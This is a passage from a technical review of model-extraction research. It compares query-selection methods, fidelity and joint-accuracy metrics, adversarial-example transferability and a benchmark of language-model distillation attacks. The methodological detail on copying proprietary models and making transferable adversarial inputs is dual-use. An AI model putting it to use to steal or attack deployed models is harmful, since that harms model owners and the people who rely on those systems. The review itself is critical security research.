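| ChemProt | 24.7 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 64.9 |
| FOMC | 41.0 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 54.0 | 67.1 |
| HeadLine | 78.7 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| FPB | 65.9 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 73.0 |

With the Llama model as the substitute, QEDKS scored highest on five of the six tests. With Gemma-2 9B, it scored highest on all six. Its average gain with the Llama model was 12.0 points, compared with 9.7 for 500 unselected questions, so careful selection increased the gain by about a quarter. The comparison puts EvoKD at a disadvantage because it normally writes its own prompts and here could only reorder prompts written by others.

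The paper overstates how few queries QEDKS needs. It says that QEDKS reached 59.5% on MedQA with 30% of its budget, already above both rivals' final scores, but EvoKD's final score in the table is 60.5%. It also says that both rivals levelled off below 73% on PubMedQA, but the table lists Model Leeching at 74.3%. QEDKS still passed Model Leeching on MedQA with about 150 queries instead of 500, which is a real reduction if the figure is right.

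Methods with the same query limit may also cost different amounts to run. In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, each round sends the target one question and sometimes a second query asking it to explain a mistake. Unless those explanations count towards the limit, 500 rounds could use up to 1,000 queries. The questions also ask for definitions and explanations, so the answers are probably longer than answers to test questions, but the paper doesn't report token counts.

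Removing parts of the method one at a time suggests which ones helped. Without follow-up questions, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on MedQA and 1.8 on FOMC, a test on US monetary policy. Without the feedback from the substitute's errors and uncertainty, it fell by 3.1 points on MedQA but only 0.1 on FOMC. Without clustering, it fell by 1.2 points on MedQA and 0.6 on FOMC. The full method's scores varied by about a point, so the benefit of clustering could be chance. That fits the earlier text experiments, in which the relevance of the prompts mattered more than how well they were spread out.

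Li and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the field, which is hard to reconcile with a general target like ChatGPT-4.1, because such a model is unlikely to mention anaphylaxis unless the prompt mentions medicine. The claim would make more sense for a specialised target whose answers reveal its subject. All six tests also have short, checkable answers, so they don't show whether QEDKS would copy a target's ability to write a long medical report.

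### Worked reasoning and the choice of questions

Since Gudibande and colleagues ran their tests, developers have trained models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Such a response shows a method as well as a result, and the method, unlike an isolated fact, can carry over to other problems. A well-chosen question is therefore more valuable to someone copying the model, but also much more expensive.

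Jiang's experiment shows how much the worked steps in an answer can matter, even when the target's separate reasoning mode is switched off. A substitute trained on 10,000 full answers solved 67.8% of the competition mathematics problems, while one trained on only the final results from those answers solved 31.4%. Programming scores did not fall, probably because a program is itself the worked solution. The drop in mathematics may overstate how much the substitute learned from the target's reasoning, because the substitute was already capable before training and thousands of bare results could have taught it to stop writing out steps it needed. Cutting answers off at 512 tokens did little damage in any of the three subjects tested. This suggests that a copier does not always need the longest answers, although Jiang's targets may often have finished within that limit.

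The most informative tests of question selection come from researchers who distil reasoning models openly. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. They selected 1,000 of these for quality, difficulty and diversity. They removed badly formatted examples, dropped questions that two smaller models could already solve, and favoured those with long reasoning. They then sorted the remaining questions by subject and drew from many subjects.

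The difficulty filter is one way to choose queries where the substitute fails, but it checks the models' answers for mistakes instead of relying on uncertainty, so it also catches confident errors. It works only for questions with a known answer.

Muennighoff and colleagues then trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on different selections and tested it on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.

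| Training questions | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000 chosen for diversity alone | 8 |
| 1,000 with the longest reasoning | 10 |
| 1,000 chosen by all three criteria | 15 |
| All 59,000 | 16 |

Training on 1,000 questions chosen by all three criteria worked almost as well as training on 59,000. But the test has only 30 problems, so a score of 15 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The table therefore can't show that choosing for diversity alone is worse than choosing at random. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned to reason during pretraining and that the 1,000 examples only brought this ability out. If so, the result fits Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion that the starting model matters most. It also shows that, with a strong enough starting model, a small set of prompts can change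 much more than style.

*OpenThoughts* (2025), by Guha, Marten and colleagues, tested each stage of building a much larger dataset for reasoning. Selecting hard questions helped there too. Filtering questions by difficulty, as rated by a language model, or by the length of a model's answers worked better than filtering with embeddings. Sampling up to 16 answers per question was an effective way to get more data from a limited supply of questions. Discarding answers that failed a check did not significantly improve results, which agrees with Jiang's results for deliberately wrong answers. The model with the highest scores was not the best one to learn from.

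The two projects reached different conclusions about diversity. Muennighoff and colleagues made it one of their three criteria, and their best small selection covered many subjects. Guha and colleagues got better results by taking questions from the best one or two sources than by mixing eight or sixteen. Part of the disagreement arises because a single source can cover many subjects, and adding a sixteenth source usually means adding a worse one, so the second experiment measures quality as well as diversity. The datasets also differ in size. A random thousand questions can easily miss a subject, while hundreds of thousands from one good source probably include most of what the tests require. Neither experiment supports choosing prompts for diversity alone. Settling the question would require varying the range of subjects while holding quality and difficulty fixed, which neither project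 did.

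## Measuring success against a classifier

Researchers usually judge a substitute classifier by its accuracy (the share of test inputs it gets right) or its fidelity (the share on which it gives the target's answer). Accuracy is more common. Of the 44 papers on image classifiers whose experiments Oliynyk and colleagues tabulated, 26 report accuracy but not fidelity. Their results show that the copier obtained a useful classifier, but not how closely it resembles the target. Fidelity measures that resemblance more directly, but two models can agree simply because both are right.

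### Agreement without copying

Suppose that two models sort images into ten classes and each is 95% accurate. Neither has learned from the other, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. For accuracies a and b and k classes, their expected agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

which is 0.9025 + 0.0003, or about 90.3%. A fidelity of 90% between two such models is therefore no evidence of copying. At 60% accuracy, the same formula gives 38%, so high fidelity to a weak target is much harder to explain as coincidence.

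Models' errors are rarely independent, because some inputs, such as a blurred photograph of a distant bird, are hard for every model. Two separately trained models therefore probably agree more often than the formula predicts. Establishing a baseline for fidelity requires training an equally accurate model without the target's answers and measuring how often it agrees with the target.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) owned both models and gave the substitute the target's probabilities. As a strict baseline, they trained a second substitute in the same way from a different, independently trained target, then measured how often it agreed with the first target. In many cases it agreed nearly as often as the first substitute did. Much of the agreement in their experiments must therefore have come from learning the same task, which any good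 model would do.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues used a baseline that is easier to produce. For each substitute, they trained a twin of the same design on the same inputs, but with the correct labels instead of the target's answers, and subtracted the twin's fidelity from the substitute's. The difference shows what the target's answers added, but part of it only reflects the substitute's higher accuracy. When trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, the twins were 35.4% accurate and the substitutes 60.8%. If the target was about 74% accurate, as their networks were when trained on all the labels, a twin could agree with it on at most 61% of images and a substitute on at most 86%. To separate imitation from accuracy, a researcher would have to give the twin more labelled images until the two were equally accurate.

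### Correct answers and copied mistakes

Joint accuracy, which Oliynyk and colleagues introduced in their tests on CIFAR-10, is the share of test inputs that the target and the substitute both get right:

Joint accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Subtracting it from fidelity leaves the inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer. Dividing each part by the number of chances to match gives two more informative scores:

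Correct answers matched = joint accuracy / target accuracy

Mistakes matched = (fidelity − joint accuracy) / (1 − target accuracy)

In one of their extractions, the target was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with 93.61% accuracy. A pretrained ResNet-34 substitute learned from its labels for 45,000 of the original images and reached 96.67% accuracy, 93.50% fidelity and 92.15% joint accuracy. It matched 92.15 / 93.61 = 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 1.35 / 6.39 = 21.13% of its mistakes. The same figures give a full breakdown of the 10,000 test images:

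| | Substitute right | Both wrong, same answer | Substitute wrong, different answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target right | 9,215 | – | 146 | 9,361 |
| Target wrong | 452 | 135 | 52 | 639 |

The substitute corrected 452 of the target's 639 mistakes. This helps anyone who wants a free replacement for the target, but it makes the substitute less useful for studying the target's weaknesses, because most of them are missing.

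The 135 shared mistakes are far more than the two or three expected if errors were independent and evenly spread. But they could have arisen without copying. Any model is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a lorry, so two models that both misclassify a photograph will often choose the same wrong class. The published tables include no model trained on the correct labels, so they don't show how many of the 135 mistakes the substitute learned from the target.

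The query pool also affected which answers the substitute matched. These are the results for the same target and substitute design, with 45,000 queries from each pool:

| Pool | Fidelity | Correct answers matched | Mistakes matched | Same answer when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.50% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 72% |
| CINIC-10 | 90.26% | 93.5% | 42.3% | 71% |
| Generated images | 77.44% | 80.1% | 39.1% | 60% |

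The substitute with the highest fidelity matched the fewest of the target's mistakes. One likely reason is that it was queried on the target's training images, which the target had labelled almost perfectly, so the answers contained few mistakes to copy. But the other two substitutes were also less accurate, and a model that makes more errors will share more of them with the target by chance. Training an otherwise identical model on the correct labels for each query pool would separate these explanations.

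Oliynyk and colleagues found higher rates of matched mistakes for their other two targets, 43.57% for SimpleNet and 51.40% for the pretrained ResNet-34, when the substitute had the same design as the target and learned from original images. The ResNet-34 rate is based on only 286 mistakes. The researchers suspect the rates were higher because the target and substitute had started in the same way, either both from scratch or both pretrained.

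### Target accuracy as a limit on fidelity

From these results, Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits the fidelity a substitute can reach. Their reasoning is easiest to follow if fidelity is written as

Fidelity = a·c + (1 − a)·m

where a is the target's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that the substitute matches, and m the share of its mistakes. Because c is usually much larger than m, a more accurate target tends to give higher fidelity. With c = 0.98 and m = 0.2, fidelity is 94.1% for a target with 95% accuracy and 78.5% for one with 75%.

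The second of these values is above the target's accuracy, so the limit is only a tendency. Fidelity exceeds the target's accuracy whenever the mistakes the substitute copies outnumber the correct answers it fails to copy. In the researchers' own tables, a ResNet-34 substitute reached 91.95% fidelity to a SimpleNet target with 91.76% accuracy, because it copied 160 mistakes and failed to copy 141 correct answers. They also list a result by Pape and colleagues with 94.09% fidelity to a target with 93.70% accuracy.

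A margin of 19 images in 10,000 could be chance, but results from Stanton and colleagues show that a substitute's fidelity can exceed its target's accuracy. They trained a small digit classifier on only 200 images, which made it 84% to 86% accurate, and then trained a substitute of the same design on its probabilities for a much larger set. The substitute agreed with the classifier on over 99% of test images, so it had copied nearly all the mistakes. On CIFAR-100, a substitute reached 77.2% fidelity to a target with 70.5% accuracy. The supposed limit holds best for very accurate targets and pretrained substitutes, which Oliynyk and colleagues mostly tested.

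### Why substitutes fall short even with ample data

The digit classifier was an easy case. With larger networks on CIFAR-100, Stanton and colleagues could not get the substitute close to full agreement with the target, even though the two often had the same design and so an exact match was possible. They tested several explanations.

One possible reason for the remaining disagreement was that the substitute was too small. When the target was an ensemble, however, doubling the substitute's depth raised agreement by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Another possible reason was that the substitute had been trained on too few of the target's outputs, or the wrong ones. Adding generated images, altering the training images and using photographs that were not in the target's training set all helped a little, but the best agreement with an ensemble of five networks was about 86%. Adding random noise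 or photographs of house numbers lowered agreement.

They favour the explanation that training fails to find the right weights. A substitute with the same design as the target, trained on inputs that included 50,000 generated images, agreed with the target on only 95% of those inputs. With heavily altered images, agreement fell to 60%. Longer training helped little. For a smaller network, agreement on the training inputs rose from 78.95% after 300 passes over the data to 83.3% after 5,000.

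They then started the substitute from a mixture of the target's final weights and random ones. With up to 25% of the target's weights in the mixture, training still ended in a poor match. With 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. A good solution therefore existed, but training could find it only when it started nearby. Starting the substitute from the target's own initial random weights made no difference to agreement. This is consistent with the advantage of pretraining, because random weights contain nothing the substitute can use.

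These experiments suggest measuring the substitute's agreement with the original model on the inputs already sent, which requires no extra queries. If agreement on those inputs is low, better training may help more than new queries. If it is high on those inputs but low on others, the queries probably missed part of the input space. This check is not a good way to rank sets of queries, because the heavily altered images gave the lowest agreement in training but better agreement on test images than several milder alterations. All of this work used probabilities, and a substitute trained on hard labels may fail for other reasons.

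Jagielski and colleagues found that randomness in training is a smaller obstacle, but one that no copier who trains a model can remove. Even variation in a graphics processor's arithmetic is enough to make two otherwise identical runs produce different models. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the target's training data and settings and still reached at most 93.4% fidelity. Methods that calculate the weights directly avoid this problem. On a small network, Jagielski and colleagues used such a method to make a copy that agreed with the target on every test sample.

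Closer agreement with the target can make a substitute more or less accurate, depending on the target. When Stanton and colleagues copied a single network into another of the same design, adding generated images raised fidelity but lowered accuracy, because the substitute had been more accurate than its target and lost that advantage as the two became more alike. Lanzillotta and colleagues found the opposite in substitutes trained on only part of the target's data. The more a substitute's fidelity exceeded its twin's, the more its accuracy did too. They take this as evidence that matching the target makes the substitute more accurate. The correlation may be partly arithmetic, since a more accurate substitute will agree more often with an accurate target anyway.

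### Comparing probabilities

Fidelity counts only the top answer. When the target returns probabilities, or when the researcher owns it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution. For target probabilities pⱼ and substitute probabilities qⱼ on one input, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ / qⱼ)

A researcher can measure the distance between the class probabilities given by the target and the substitute, then average it over the test inputs. The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical. This measure can rank substitutes differently from fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the substitute predicts the same label as the target. Suppose the target gives a photograph probabilities of 0.51 for cat and 0.49 for dog. A substitute that gives 0.49 for cat and 0.51 for dog predicts a different label, but its probabilities are closer to the target's than those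 of a substitute that gives 0.99 for cat and 0.01 for dog.

| Substitute's probabilities | Same top answer? | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.51) | No | 0.001 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | Yes | 2.26 |

Fidelity counts the first substitute as wrong and the second as right, although the first copies the target almost perfectly and the second does not reproduce its uncertainty. This difference matters to anyone who uses the probabilities, for example to send uncertain cases to a person.

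Swapping p and q in the second row changes the KL divergence from 2.26 to 0.89 bits, so researchers have to state which direction they used. A single input can also dominate the average if the target gives a class high probability and the substitute gives it almost none. A copier who receives only labels cannot calculate KL divergence.

The two measures often improve together. When Stanton and colleagues copied classifiers of film reviews, agreement was 86.5% for a single network and 90.8% for an ensemble of five, while the average divergence fell from 0.124 to 0.052. Disagreements fell by about a third and divergence by more than half, so the probabilities also became closer on many reviews where the top answer already matched.

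### Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

Most test inputs lie far from any decision boundary, where even a rough copy usually agrees with the target. Suppose the target answers "yes" to inputs above 0.60 and the substitute to inputs above 0.55. If 2% of test inputs fall between those values, fidelity is 98%. On inputs spread evenly between 0.55 and 0.65, it is only 50%. A researcher who has the target's probabilities can measure fidelity near the boundary by calculating it separately for inputs on which the target's top two classes are nearly tied.

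Transferability is a more common way to compare boundaries. The researcher alters inputs until the substitute's prediction changes, sends them to the target, and measures the share that the target also misclassifies. This is the natural measure for someone who copies a model to make adversarial examples, as Papernot and colleagues did, but the result depends heavily on how the inputs are altered.

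In the example above, both models output "no" for an input of 0.50. The smallest change that alters the substitute's output moves the input just past 0.55, where the target still outputs "no". A change of 0.20 moves the input to 0.70 and alters both outputs. The same two models therefore have a transferability of 0% or 100%, depending on the size of the change.

Oliynyk and colleagues saw something like this with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools a classifier. Between 0% and 16% of their examples fooled the target, and they suspect that the changes were too small. Papernot and colleagues had reported 84.24% against a different target. These rates don't show which substitute was the closer copy.

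In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues list the settings used in 12 papers that report transferability. Most use the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. The first changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that most increases the substitute's error. The second takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel below a limit. The largest permitted change ranges from 0.01 in one paper to 0.90 in another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 is enough to turn any photograph into a plain grey image, which the target would misclassify even if the substitute did not resemble it at all.

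A few papers use the same method and limit, including two that use projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.03, but researchers also disagree about which images to alter. The review recommends adopting the standard tests used by specialists in adversarial examples. Transferability also needs a baseline, because adversarial examples made with one model can fool another that was trained separately. The obvious baseline is the share of examples made with an independent model that fool the same target.

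### How the test set misleads

Someone copying a model in practice rarely has the target's test set, so they usually hold back some images from the query pool and measure fidelity on those. Oliynyk and colleagues compared this estimate with fidelity on the CIFAR-10 test images, using a ResNet-18 substitute and, again, the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch.

| Pool | Queries | Fidelity on held-back images | Fidelity on CIFAR-10 test images |
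|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 1,000 | 91.22% | 66.32% |
| Generated images | 45,000 | 92.94% | 77.28% |
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 67.70% | 71.49% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 77.88% | 89.64% |

With 45,000 generated images, the copier would overestimate fidelity by almost 16 points, because the images were easy to classify and the two models agreed on them more often than on real photographs. With CINIC-10, the copier would underestimate fidelity by almost 12 points, because many of the images were harder to classify than those in the test set.

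A copier who relied on the held-back images would also make worse decisions. They would choose the generated pool over CINIC-10, although CINIC-10 gave the better copy at both budgets. They might stop after 1,000 generated images, because the other 44,000 raised the estimate by less than 2 points, even though they raised real fidelity by 11. For the pretrained target, the estimate rose from 96.46% to 97.10% between 5,000 and 20,000 generated images, while fidelity on the test images fell by about 3 points.

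A small sample of realistic inputs would be a better guide. With 500 of them, an estimate near 77% has a standard error of about 2 points, much less than the 16-point error in the table. The sample uses 500 queries, and the copier has to find inputs like those the copy will handle, which they may not have.

In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues advise researchers who have the original data not to use part of the official test set as queries and the rest for testing. They warn that the remaining images may give a slightly different score than the full set, and many published methods differ by only a point or two.

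### Which published results can be compared

Even correct measurements may describe extractions of very different difficulty. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore sort the 47 papers in their review by what the copier knew or received:

- four kinds of data: original, problem-domain, unrelated natural images, or no real data
- three kinds of answer: labels, probabilities, or explanations (such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the answer)
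- whether or not the substitute had the same design as the target

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, and they argue that only results within the same combination can be fairly compared. The combination with the most papers, in which the copier uses unrelated images, receives only labels and chooses a different design, contains at most 11. Two of those papers don't make clear whether the designs differed. A quarter of the combinations contain no papers, and more than half contain three or fewer.

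The rule is a little too strict. If a copier with less knowledge gets a closer copy with the same number of queries, that is informative despite the mismatch, and Oliynyk and colleagues make such comparisons for their own results. The rule is also too lenient, because the 24 combinations leave out pretraining. In their experiments, the same substitute design had up to 17 points lower fidelity to a pretrained ResNet-34 than to one trained from scratch. They left pretraining out because most papers don't mention it. Only 7 of the 47 papers say whether the target was pretrained, and 18 say whether the substitute was.

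The papers also test a narrow range of tasks. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the 47 papers, and all but two use CIFAR-10 or one of two simple sets of small greyscale images. A method that performs best on these datasets may not perform best on the kinds of classifiers companies sell.

Because of these problems, the review recommends that researchers state what the copier knows before running any experiments and check whether the query pool overlaps with the target's data. They should compare a new method with earlier ones from the same combination, using the same target or one of similar accuracy, and remove each part of the method in turn to see what it contributes. The review also recommends testing against defences and real services, with attention to the ethics of copying someone's model, and publishing code and negative results. Surprisingly, it doesn't recommend training a model without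 the target's answers, even though a lot of agreement can arise without copying.

For other researchers to compare a result, a paper should state at least:

- the target's task, design and accuracy, and whether it was pretrained
- the source of the queries, and any overlap with the target's training or test data
- the type of answer returned, and the number of queries, including those used for validation
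- the substitute's design and starting weights, and its score before it saw any of the target's answers
- the source and size of the test set
- accuracy, fidelity and joint accuracy, with their variation over repeated runs
- the fidelity of an equally accurate model trained without the target's answers
- for transferability, the method, the largest permitted change, the images altered and the score of an independent model

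## Measuring success against a language model

Researchers can measure a substitute classifier's fidelity by counting how often its labels match the target's, but two good answers from a language model may share hardly any words. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether a substitute language model can do the target's tasks (capability), whether it answers as the target does (fidelity), and whether its text is sound. Zhao and colleagues group agreement between answers and similarity of benchmark scores as functional similarity, but the two can differ widely. A substitute that answers every arithmetic problem correctly with only a number has the target's capability but doesn't explain its answers as the target does.

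### Capability and the share of the gap recovered

Researchers usually measure capability by accuracy on benchmarks, public sets of questions with known answers. For a mathematics problem, the model writes a solution and a program checks the final number. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher often calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and counts the most probable option as its answer. The model writes nothing in this case, so one that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still do well on the test.

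Accuracy alone doesn't show what the target's answers contributed. The share of the gap recovered does, by comparing the substitute's score before and after training with the target's:

Share recovered = (after − before) / (target − before)

If training raises a substitute's score from 40% to 60% and the target scores 80%, the substitute has closed half the gap. Dividing 60 by 80 gives 75%, but the same calculation would have given 50% before the first query.

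The share of the gap recovered is unreliable when the gap is small. If the substitute scores 78% before training and the target scores 80%, an error of one point in the substitute's final score changes the share by 50 percentage points. The share can also exceed 100%, if the substitute outscores the target, or fall below zero, if training lowers the substitute's score.

### Comparing answers with the target's

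BERTScore compares two texts by the meaning of their words in context. A pretrained language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. The method pairs each token in the substitute's answer with the most similar token in the target's and averages the similarities, which gives the precision P. Doing the same from the target's side gives the recall R, and the score combines them:

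F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Even unrelated English sentences score highly on this scale, so researchers often rescale it using b, the average score of unrelated pairs:

Rescaled score = (F1 − b) / (1 − b)

If b is 0.83, a raw score of 0.89 becomes about 0.35, and anything below 0.83 becomes negative. BERTScore does not check facts, so "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" would score as very similar. A bare "1932" would score poorly against a paragraph that gives the same year.

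A researcher who can see both models' token probabilities can compare those instead. *On-Policy Transition Distillation* (2026) averages the KL divergence over the T tokens of a response:

D = (1/T) Σₜ KL(qₜ‖pₜ)

Here qₜ and pₜ are the substitute's and the target's probabilities for the token at position t. This is called the reverse KL divergence because the substitute's probabilities come first.

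Measures based on probabilities depend on the source of the text. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compared the probabilities that a target and its substitute gave to the same sentences. On test questions, their probabilities were closer for sentences the substitute had written than for those the target had written.

A substitute stuck in a loop can appear even closer to the target. After a phrase has repeated a few times, the target may give each further token a probability of 0.99, so the text scores only about 0.015 bits per token. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reports that, for two pairs of models, the most repetitive substitutes scored best on two measures of closeness to the target. The paper therefore also measures how well the substitute predicts text written by the target, where looping gives no advantage.

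Fidelity to a language model needs a baseline, as it does for a classifier. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) describes substitutes that each learned from three targets, which specialised in mathematics, code and logic. For each subject, the paper takes a substitute's similarity to that subject's specialist and subtracts its similarity to the closest other target. On mathematics, one training method gave a margin of +0.037. Another gave −0.028, so the substitute's probabilities were closer to the code specialist's than to the mathematics specialist's, which a similarity score for the mathematics specialist alone would not have revealed.

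### When the target disagrees with itself

Suppose a target that samples its tokens answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Two of its own answers agree with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A copy that always outputs A matches the target 70% of the time. The table shows the match rate for several copies and the total variation distance between each copy's probabilities and the target's.

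| How often the copy says A | Match rate | Distance from the target's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 58% | 0 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 |

The copy with the highest match rate is the furthest from the target, so a substitute can score higher by losing the target's variation. The effect grows with the length of the answer. If an answer contains 20 independent choices like this one, the target reproduces its own answer about once in 54,000 attempts, while a copy that always takes the likelier option matches it about once in 1,250.

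In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the target's agreement with itself as a reference. Their target was a language model playing traders in a simulated market, and their substitute was a much smaller network that writes no text. They ran the target again 20 times on each of 1,998 decisions to buy or sell. The target repeated its recorded decision 93.7% of the time when it kept its earlier analysis of the market, and 78.6% of the time when it first wrote a new one. The substitute matched the recorded decisions 91.0% and 72.5% of the time, respectively, which is 97.1% and 92.3% of the target's own rates.

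These ratios make the substitute look better than it is. The match rates are averages over the two kinds of decision, so a program that always buys would score 50%, which is 63.6% of the target's self-agreement rate in the harder case. The substitute closed about 94% of the gap between 50% and the target's self-agreement rate in the easier case, and 79% in the harder one. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this floor and that a ratio can exceed 100%. The copy that always answers A would reach 121% (0.70 / 0.58).

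The target model in Liu and colleagues' benchmark does not sample its answers, so the benchmark cannot show whether a substitute copies the range of answers a user might get from a service that does.

### Human and model judges

Judges can compare long answers that no formula handles well. Asking them which answer is better measures quality, while asking which is more like the target's measures fidelity. People can also confuse the two, as crowd workers did in a study by Gudibande and colleagues when imitations of ChatGPT's style misled them.

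Many researchers now use a language model as the judge. This is cheaper, but the judge has a bias that matters especially for copied models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate substitutes on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the substitutes against one another.

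To measure the bias, they compared how often a substitute won when its own target judged and when the other target in the pair did. If a substitute wins 60% of its contests under its own target and 40% under the other, its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that. The bias for a pair is the mean of this percentage for the two substitutes. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with one type of substitute and 27.9% with another. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias is common but not universal.

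A researcher who lets the target model judge its copy risks overstating the copy's quality. Li, Sun and colleagues found that this bias was largest for the smallest copies, which they suspect learn mostly repeated surface features such as format.

### Repetition

Rep-4 measures how much a text repeats itself. It counts every run of four consecutive tokens and finds the share that duplicates another run in the same answer:

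Rep-4 = 1 − (number of different runs / total number of runs)

The text "the cat sat on the cat sat on the cat sat on" has nine runs of four words but only four distinct ones, so its Rep-4 is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. Some repetition is normal in code and mathematics, and a very short answer has little room to repeat. The target's Rep-4 is therefore a better standard for the copy than zero.

### Six methods with 1,000 queries

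The benchmark by Liu and colleagues reports all three kinds of result for six extraction methods. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every substitute started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Besides Model Leeching, LoRD and QEDKS, the comparison includes three methods that differ mainly in training:

- SeqKD is ordinary fine-tuning on the target's complete answers.
- SODA starts from the SeqKD substitute and trains it to prefer the target's answers to its own.
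- GAD trains the substitute against a discriminator that tries to tell its answers from the target's.

Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks. BERTScore is the rescaled version, averaged over answers to 3,000 separate prompts.

| Method | Accuracy | BERTScore | Rep-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
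| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

Model Leeching came within 0.1 points of the best accuracy but had the lowest BERTScore. QEDKS had the highest BERTScore but only the fourth-best accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Model Leeching trains its substitute on bare answers, so the substitute gives short ones, whereas QEDKS uses complete replies. Model Leeching's low Rep-4 probably has the same cause and doesn't indicate better writing. On average, GAD's answers were as repetitive as the sentence about the cat.

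The average accuracy also hides differences between tasks. The next table gives percent accuracy on school science (ARC-Challenge), everyday situations (HellaSwag), exam questions (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), ambiguous references (WinoGrande) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
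| SeqKD | 51.88 | 72.20 | 58.64 | 31.82 | 67.25 | 84.84 |
| Model Leeching | 55.97 | 72.18 | 63.35 | 31.95 | 65.35 | 77.48 |
| LoRD | 49.23 | 66.37 | 46.40 | 33.41 | 64.56 | 84.46 |
| SODA | 51.96 | 72.09 | 58.47 | 32.19 | 66.93 | 85.06 |
| GAD | 48.38 | 70.80 | 35.10 | 26.19 | 68.27 | 86.05 |
| QEDKS | 50.26 | 66.82 | 58.52 | 33.90 | 61.01 | 84.08 |

GAD has the best mathematics score and by far the worst score on exam questions. Model Leeching has the reverse pattern, perhaps because training on bare answers helps the substitute pick an option but makes it less likely to work through a problem.

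Small differences in these tables mean little. The number of test questions alone gives the average accuracy a standard error of about half a point, and each method was trained only once. In a later experiment in the same paper, SeqKD with the same pair of models and budget scored 58.29% accuracy and a BERTScore of 0.374. The paper does not explain the 2.8-point change in accuracy, which is larger than the gap between QEDKS and the leading methods.

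Model Leeching and QEDKS also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times that of SeqKD, and went through the data twice instead of once. These training settings may explain some of the differences between the methods' results.

### From 100 to 10,000 queries

Liu and colleagues tested four of the methods at two other budgets. For SeqKD and SODA, each smaller set of queries was part of the larger one.

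| Method | Queries | Accuracy | BERTScore | Rep-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 100 | 60.70% | 0.343 | 0.121 |
| SeqKD | 1,000 | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SeqKD | 10,000 | 60.54% | 0.139 | 0.464 |
| Model Leeching | 100 | 61.68% | 0.337 | 0.122 |
| Model Leeching | 1,000 | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| Model Leeching | 10,000 | 56.30% | −0.009 | 0.048 |
| QEDKS | 100 | 59.88% | 0.350 | 0.123 |
| QEDKS | 1,000 | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
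| QEDKS | 10,000 | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.123 |
| SODA | 100 | 60.86% | 0.344 | 0.122 |
| SODA | 1,000 | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SODA | 10,000 | 61.44% | 0.159 | 0.406 |

A hundredfold increase in queries raised accuracy only for SODA, by 0.6 points, and did not improve BERTScore for any method. With SeqKD and SODA, the substitutes' text became much more repetitive at 10,000 queries, but their accuracy barely changed. This is partly because five of the six benchmarks use the probabilities the substitute assigns to fixed options, and only GSM8K requires it to write an answer.

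SeqKD's substitute wrote less like the target when trained on more of the target's answers, which is odd. The paper doesn't identify the cause, but a problem with the training settings is plausible, because the researchers didn't tune them separately for each budget. The result therefore doesn't show that 10,000 answers are inherently less useful than 1,000.

The 100-query runs suggest a bigger problem, which is that the scores may owe little to extraction. All four substitutes had nearly the same accuracy, BERTScore and Rep-4, although they were trained differently. SeqKD used batches of 32, so with 100 examples it adjusted the substitute's weights no more than four times, and by small amounts. The most likely explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had roughly these scores before any extraction. It was already a capable model, from the same developer and model family as the target.

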